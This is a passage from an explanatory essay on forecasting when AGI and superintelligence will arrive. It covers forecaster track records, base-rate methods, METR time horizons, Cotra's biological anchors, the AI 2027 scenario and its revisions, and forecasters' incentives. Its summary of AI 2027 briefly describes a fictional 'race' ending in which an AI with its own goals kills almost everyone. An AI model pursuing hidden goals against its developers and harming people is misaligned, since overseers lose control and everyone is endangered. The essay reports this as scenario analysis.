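| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models drove all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

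Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Forecasters overestimated progress in some green technologies, so they were not cautious about every invention. The typical forecaster was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change or extending the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical forecaster, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

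### LEAP's definition of AGI and its date

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since mid-2025. Repeated questions show how views change, and many of the questions have deadlines within a few years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

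- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

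The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40% and moves the 50% date to around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, so it should be easier to meet than the "every task" milestone in the researcher survey. Yet the panel gave a later date in 2026 than the researchers had given in 2023. The two groups differ, and the LEAP question also requires a majority of the panel to agree, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat either date as the experts' view.

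An AI system nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best system had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours on software tasks. The median expert expected the record to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

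LEAP's first report also had a framing problem, in a question that described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* argued that even the slow option described fast progress, so someone who expected less had nothing to choose. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed another problem. The question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events, rather than how likely each scenario was. Suppose everyone is certain that progress will be moderate, but also knows that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. The correct answer for "rapid" is then 25%, although nobody expects rapid progress. The institute revised its report after the criticism.

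### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who expected fast progress predicted benchmark results more accurately. The AI Digest newsletter invited its readers to forecast several AI results for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the answers from all 421 participants. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
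|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
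| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly right about two of the five benchmarks, greatly underestimated Cybench scores, and overestimated only SWE-Bench Verified. Their largest error was on revenue. The starting figure was out of date, and revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But even from that level, the doubling or tripling that many forecasters expected would have given at most $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

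Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

### Todd's comparison of the groups

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared the different groups' forecasts in October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it.

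| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030; most others were lower | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026; the average in every group was lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
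| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Around the start of 2025, readers who took the AI Digest survey correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of about 40% for the end of the year. Todd made his forecast in August, with several more months of evidence, but expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected even less. The panel's greater expertise evidently didn't help with this question.

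Todd blames his own low forecasts on two mistakes. He gave too much weight to the chance that progress would return to its slower pace from before 2024, and he misjudged how test scores rise. On a hard test, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the same number of extra points each year will predict scores that are too low for most of the rise. These errors don't reflect any deep view about AI, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected them.

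He judges the company leaders generously, writing that they were too optimistic by "only a little" and that a reader would have done well to assume that things they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Eighteen months is three times the promised wait. That hardly matters for a product launch, but by the same factor, superintelligence promised in ten years could take thirty. The comparison with the panel is also rough, because the panel answered numerical questions, while most of the leaders made their predictions in speeches and interviews without exact terms.

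The correct forecasts about GDP and jobs are important because they concern the part of the prediction that would affect most people. Test scores rose much faster than expected, while the wider economy changed about as little as expected. Customers found the systems worth paying for, and revenue grew faster than even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had assumed. But at $100 billion a year, revenue is still small relative to the world economy.

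### From next year's tests to superintelligence

There is some reason to move long-range dates earlier. If AI keeps reaching levels of ability years before forecasters expect, they are probably underestimating how fast it progresses, and that presumably affected their dates for AGI too. The LEAP panel has begun to adjust. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, its experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040.

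It is much harder to say how far the dates should move. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it nearly did so more than three years early. Shortening every other forecast in proportion would be a mistake, because a computer can check FrontierMath's answers, and superintelligence would also have to master the open-ended work where AI has improved more slowly.

Forecasters can also expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about whether high scores bring AI close to doing real jobs. Because people on both sides of that question can predict the same scores, a correct prediction doesn't show whose AGI date is more likely.

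The available records fit that explanation. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late. In the 2022 tournament, the people with the best short-range scores did not share a particular view about long-range risks, including the risk from AI. Forecasts made eight years ahead can be checked in 2030, when the tournament's next large group of questions closes. Until then, a good record on AI benchmarks is a reason to trust someone's forecast for next year's benchmarks, but only a weak reason to trust their date for superintelligence.

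AI forecasting systems are now close to the best humans on short-range questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The AI systems still have the same limitation as most superforecasters, because their record comes from questions that close within months.

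## What can base rates, trends and models tell us?

A forecaster's good record on short-range questions only weakly supports their date for superintelligence, so readers also have to judge the reasoning behind the date. Forecasters mostly reason from how often comparable things have happened (base rates), from a trend they extend, or from a model that combines several trends. Estimates from base rates put the chance of human-level AI within twenty years anywhere from about 2% to 57%, depending on choices that the data can't settle. Trends in AI's abilities have been a better guide to the next year or two, though they mainly track software tasks with clear answers. The best-known forecasting models went wrong because of one or two inputs that their builders had largely guessed.

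### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and considered every value of that chance equally likely at the start. For AGI, each year of research is a trial that has failed. After n failures, the rule gives the next year a chance of 1/(n + 2), so the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To get the chance that all of the next m years fail, multiply the yearly chances. Most of the terms cancel:

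(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of success within m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

AI research became a field at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. The seventy years since then without AGI give a 20/91, or 22%, chance of AGI in the next twenty. If the count starts instead in 2012, when deep learning began to beat older methods at recognising images, there are only 14 years without AGI, and the chance rises to 20/35, or 57%, even though only the starting year has changed.

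The rule also gives absurd answers for the early years. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance for the first year rises to 92%. After seventy years without AGI, the length of a trial hardly matters, but the high starting chance still inflates the result.

### Davidson's refinement

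In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose the starting chance. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/X, his preferred version gives

chance of AGI within m years after n failures = m/(n + m + X − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. Someone in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within roughly X years. To choose X, Davidson considered technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and past inventions that transformed work and society. He favoured values from 100 to 1,000. The table applies the formula to the twenty years from 2026.

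| Chance of success in the first year, 1956 | Chance of AGI in the next 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 22% |
| 1/100 | 11% |
| 1/300 | 5% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% |

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. So Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many trials. With a middling starting chance, counting calendar years gave a 4% chance by 2036, researchers' work gave 8%, and computing power gave 15%. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, and he considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

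A long run of failures is only weak evidence against success in the next year. If the chance of success starts at 1 in 300 per year, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought that, as judged from the field's start in 1956, it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

The method leaves out what AI can do. Davidson did this deliberately, imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort people were putting into developing AI and whether AGI existed yet. That person would not know that AI can now write working software, so the result is a starting point for a forecast and still needs adjusting for all the other evidence.

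### The burden of proof

A forecaster who starts with a lower probability needs stronger evidence to reach 50%. Starting from 8%, the forecaster needs evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by the stated date as if it isn't. Starting from 1 in 1,000, the evidence has to be 999 times as likely.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky used this idea to examine the common reaction that such forecasts are too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. He thought the reaction usually comes from a simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. For example, almost no start-up becomes the next Google, whatever its founders expect. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would exist by 2036, and about a 50% chance by 2060, so he looked for the comparisons that would count most heavily against his forecast.

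One base-rate argument is that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history, since there are so many others. Karnofsky answered that this century is clearly unusual, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. After adjusting for this, he got a probability of about 1 in 1,000, which he admitted was still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

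Forecasts based on economic growth also depend on the starting date, as with the choice between 1956 and 2012. Growth has been a few per cent a year for two centuries, and on that record a sudden explosion looks very unlikely. But over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer history reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

### Prophecies and revolutions

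The choice of reference class can matter even more. A sceptic might compare superhuman AI with prophecies that the world was about to end or be saved. If 200 such prophecies had all failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a chance of about 0.5%. A believer might compare it with farming and industry, the two great changes in economic growth. Two changes in about 10,000 years also give a low chance of another, about 0.4% in any twenty-year period. But the world economy doubled very roughly ten times between the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and it has doubled seven or eight times since. Someone who counts doublings instead of years could conclude that another change is nearly due, although this depends on a single earlier interval.

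Claims are classed as prophecies because of how people talk about them, while the class of revolutions is based on what the technology did. Failed prophecies are a good reason to discount an enthusiast's word, but little reason to doubt measurements made by people who had nothing to gain from the result. A forecaster who can't choose between the classes can average their estimates. With equal weights, 0.5% and 20% average to about 10%, so including the sceptical class only about halves the higher estimate.

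### Kurzweil's curves

Trend forecasts use evidence about technology that base rates leave out. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations a second $1,000 could buy, from the mechanical tabulators of about 1900 to modern chips. The points rose steadily through five kinds of machine, and he argued that whenever one technology reached its limits, another took over. He extended the curve and compared it with his estimate of the human brain's computing power. He based his date for the singularity, 2045, only on the amount of hardware. By then, he calculated, each year's new machines would be about a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined.

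Another of his charts plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and shows the gaps between them shrinking towards the present. This is much weaker evidence, because people remember more events from the recent past than from the distant past. A list written in almost any century would therefore show the gaps shrinking towards that century.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons measure what AI systems can do, so a forecaster who extends them doesn't have to convert hardware into ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, attempt software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has only experts' estimates.) An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to

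chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The curve usually falls gently. If a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours, b is about 0.83, and the formula gives the system a one-in-eight chance of completing a task that takes a person a working month. Horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

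Growth in the horizon has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve hours.

The table shows how long a four-hour horizon would take to reach a working month and a working year if it doubled every four or seven months.

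| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 5.4 | 21.5 months | 38 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 9.0 | 36 months | 63 months |

An error in the doubling time changes these dates much more than an error in the starting level. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but at a doubling every four months, that range covers only about 15 months of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks,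 a possible bias that remains untested.

So far, these extrapolations have mainly erred by predicting too little progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend, but by early March she thought that was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Late in 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* used the trend to predict an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, which an AI system reached by May.

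In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt used the same trend to argue against Anthropic's prediction of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. To meet that date, AI would have had to complete most two-week engineering tasks inside the company by June 2026, which is far above the trend. Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance. He said it would be proven wrong if AI obviously still couldn't do AI research without human help by July 2027.

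### What extending the line assumes

Anyone who extends the line assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep growing. But Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that AI companies can't keep increasing their computing power and research staff at the present rate into the 2030s. AI that did the research could, however, speed up progress. He therefore prefers to plot horizons against the resources that go into AI instead of against the date.

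Extending the line also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. A tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, which may make their progress in those years look faster than it was but can't explain the fast doubling since then.

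Measurement has become harder as models have improved. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but had measured how long humans take on only five of them. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

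The biggest assumption is that the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and the human times come from people new to the project. AI did much worse on the open-ended tasks in the November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

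Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons he derived from general test scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But he found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, the date when AI can do a month of METR's tasks will be a poor guide to when it can do a month of a researcher's job.

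### Cotra's biological anchors

Models try to link trends to AGI. The most influential early one was Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that Cotra first estimated how much computing it might take to train an AGI, using comparisons with nature such as the computing power of a human brain and all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. She took a weighted average of several such anchors. Then she estimated how fast "effective compute" would grow, meaning the computing available for training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. In her model, AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the required amount, around the 2050s.

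The growth rate mattered more to Cotra's forecast than the anchors, which critics mocked. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that works on tasks lasting hours or days, would barely have changed the date. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold, because computing grew 3.6-fold and software became three times as efficient each year. She had expected software efficiency to rise by only about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

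In a simplified calculation, if the gap were a factor of a trillion, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12. In 2023 Davidson updated the model to let AI speed up research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, concludes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late, but this assumes that AGI will arrive around 2030. So far the evidence shows only that one input to her model was badly wrong. Cotra had warned readers about that input, but the model used a single value for it instead of a range. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

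### How *AI 2027* works

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a story, a few months at a time, about a fictional company called OpenBrain, and supports it with numerical forecasts. In the story, AI takes over the company's programming early in 2027, then its research, and becomes superintelligent by about the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people pause long enough to make the AI safe, partly by luck.

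*AI 2027* is named for the year its writers considered most likely, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he expected a slower outcome about four times in five. Many readers took the story as a firm prediction for 2027.

The timeline model behind the story first extended the trend in METR's time horizons, then estimated how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Lifland gave 45% weight to steady exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. His argument for faster growth is that AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite.

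Critics of the timeline model objected most strongly to this faster curve. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings then fit into 40 months, however short the horizon was at the start. From four hours, the horizon reaches a working year in about 24 months. From four minutes it takes about 32, so an AI with a horizon one-sixtieth as long would be only eight months behind. With steady four-month doublings, it would be almost two years behind. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve, and there is little evidence for that shape. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date. Lifland set the shape partly by asking himself how much harder a 500-year task is than a 100-year one. He says the method's two biggest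 limitations are the difficulty of setting this shape and people's wild disagreement about how long a horizon AI would need to replace programmers.

Some contributors to the forecasts also disagreed with the result. One of them, the forecasting company FutureSearch, expected everything to happen much later, because real experiments can take months and programmers need to know a lot about their own organisation.

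### How its forecasts have done

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for its authors to grade it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the pace of actual progress with the pace in the story, and in February 2026 put it at about 65%. Some of the results were these:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
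| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. One published graph was also wrong. Time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace it showed, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model it was meant to show. By July, with more data, the graders put overall progress at about 75% of the predicted pace, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

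The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from test scores and data centres. AI was speeding up research by only 17% as much as *AI 2027* had predicted, on its authors' own estimate. The objection was strong because the whole story depends on that speed-up. One of the authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast, which shows that customers valued the systems but not that the systems were accelerating research. METR's November assessment of Anthropic gave better evidence on that, and it pointed the other way.

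### The moving dates

The authors have changed their dates several times, as the table of medians shows. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a more advanced AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
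|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | AGI | 2028 | About 2031 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo's date for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 and then to about the end of 2029. In 2026 it began to move earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave faster growth in time horizons as one reason. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

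Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and added two others, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the second, the gain in speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also calculated a doubling time of 3.6 months from surveys of Anthropic's employees, which would move the date to November 2027.

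The three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But all three extended recent trends in the same few companies, so their agreement was weak evidence for those dates. The authors changed their forecast sharply within three months.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment, which implied that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The pace had doubled, and other causes would explain a factor of 1.2, which left a factor of about 1.7 for AI. That speed-up put the world five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of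 their model, which predicted the fastest progress of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

### Responsiveness or unreliability?

A forecaster who never changed a date after evidence like this would be ignoring the evidence. But someone who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so honest revisions shouldn't follow a predictable direction. It is mildly reassuring that these dates moved later and then earlier, whereas Kurzweil's date for rapidly rising life expectancy kept moving later. This is only a weak test, because random guesses would also move both ways. The forecasters also publish their reasons and their earlier dates, so readers can check each change.

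The size of the November change is harder to defend. In August, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 18% by the end of 2027. To move from 18% to more than 50%, he needed evidence at least four and a half times as likely if an automated coder was coming by then as if it wasn't. A superhuman researcher is a harder milestone, so it would require even stronger evidence. METR's finding could be that strong. But at the low end of METR's range, where the pace had risen only 1.3 times, the same calculation implies that AI multiplies progress by about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

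The models look unreliable. When a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and it happens anyway, either the event was unlikely or the model is wrong. A search for mistakes in this model reached no firm conclusion. One of the new estimates came from rerunning the old model and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7 times in November. Those futures gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. But if the model is wrong, the few runs that match November's figure may match it for the wrong reasons. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May moved the dates later. Simpler extrapolations mostly gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

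The authors have responded to evidence, but their models have made them too confident between revisions. Lifland's median moved by about a year and a half between January and April 2026, and by more than two years between August and November. The next good evidence could move it just as far in either direction, so the 2027 date isn't reliable to the nearest year.

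## Do interests and beliefs distort the predictions?

Many people who predict superhuman AI gain money, funding or attention when others believe them, and many who dismiss it have reputations that depend on being right. These interests are a good reason to discount a forecaster's unsupported word, but they reveal little about whether the forecast is true. Another way to judge forecasts is to look at what people do with their money. Long-term interest rates are far lower than a standard economic model predicts they would be if investors expected explosive growth or human extinction soon, though economists disagree about how much that proves.

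### Who gains from a forecast

Company leaders have the most obvious interest. Son predicted superintelligence by 2047 while raising a $100 billion fund, and Huang, who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, sells chips to AI companies. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. An early declaration would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration.

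Researchers need grants, and campaigners need attention. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which set out ambitious plans for a single summer, was a grant application to the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid about half of what the organisers requested. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded with proposals for governing AI, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*.

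The AI investor Marc Andreessen claimed in 2023 that some chief executives who warn about AI are "self-interested opportunists", because regulation would protect them from new competitors. But Andreessen invests in start-ups, which would benefit from light regulation, so his accusation could be self-interested too. Sceptics also have positions to protect. Marcus, who dismissed Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics, has argued for years that today's methods have basic flaws.

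None of these examples shows that anyone said something they didn't believe. People who think AGI is close are more likely to start or join an AI company, so many people at AI companies would predict early dates even if nobody exaggerated. AI Impacts found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, which could be due to exaggeration or to this difference in who enters the field.

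### When a motive should lower trust

A speaker with a motive to make a claim may still be right, but the claim is weaker evidence if the speaker would probably have made it even if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a chief executive then predicts that it will. If the executive was 90% likely to predict this were AGI coming and 80% likely were it not, the listener should raise the estimate only to 22%. If a researcher with nothing to gain made the same prediction, and was 90% likely to do so in the first case and 20% likely in the second, the listener should raise the estimate to 53%.

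A motive should therefore lower trust most when listeners have to take the speaker's word, as with claims about an unreleased model or a private definition of AGI. The motive hardly matters when they can check the claim. Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because each step followed, and Anthropic's interest in the result made no difference. A statement deserves extra weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over fears about AI, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

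Forecasters with no financial interest in AI can also be wrong. According to Todd, company leaders were slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while superforecasters, most of whom had no such interest, clearly underestimated it.

### The comparison with religious prophecy

Some critics think the forecasters' beliefs are a bigger problem than their finances. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison between AI forecasts and religious belief in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, people suffer in a flawed world, but a radically better one will soon replace it, and they will enter the new world in purified bodies. In the AI version, the flaws are ignorance and mortal bodies, and the purified body is a machine or a simulation that runs a copy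 of the mind. Geraci also thought these promises helped win prestige and funding for AI and robotics.

Kurzweil's own language can sound religious. Fisher and Severini note that he has called the singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread until it saturates the universe. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." But Kurzweil says he bases his forecasts on data on the exponential growth of computing.

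Forecasts of superhuman AI do resemble religious prophecy, but that doesn't show they are wrong. Nuclear war also sounds like an ancient prophecy of fire from the sky, and it became possible in 1945. The comparison is more useful as a warning about how believers treat failure. In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger studied a small group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world on a particular date. When no flood came, the most committed members decided that their faith had prevented it and began to seek publicity. Readers can therefore check how a forecaster responds to a missed date. Kurzweil rated his own predictions 86% correct, far higher than independent graders did, which is a bad sign. The *AI 2027* forecasters, by contrast, published their misses and moved their dates in both directions.

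### Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

Armstrong and Sotala's data gave little support to a related suspicion, that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes. She had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected it to become possible around the time they turned 70. Kurzweil has long followed a strict diet and taken supplements in the hope of living to see the singularity.

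A weaker version is that people merely expect AI at some point before they die. This is harder to test, because a 40-year-old who gives the field's usual estimate of twenty years fits it without any wishful thinking.

A better test is whether older people expect AI sooner, as they should if people choose their dates in the hope that AI will keep them alive. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Grace and her colleagues found that seniority did not predict the dates people gave. Seniority is only a rough measure of age, though, and most AI researchers don't expect AI to make them immortal. Wishful thinking may still influence a few enthusiasts, but it doesn't explain the forecasts of the field as a whole.

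### Rival views of history

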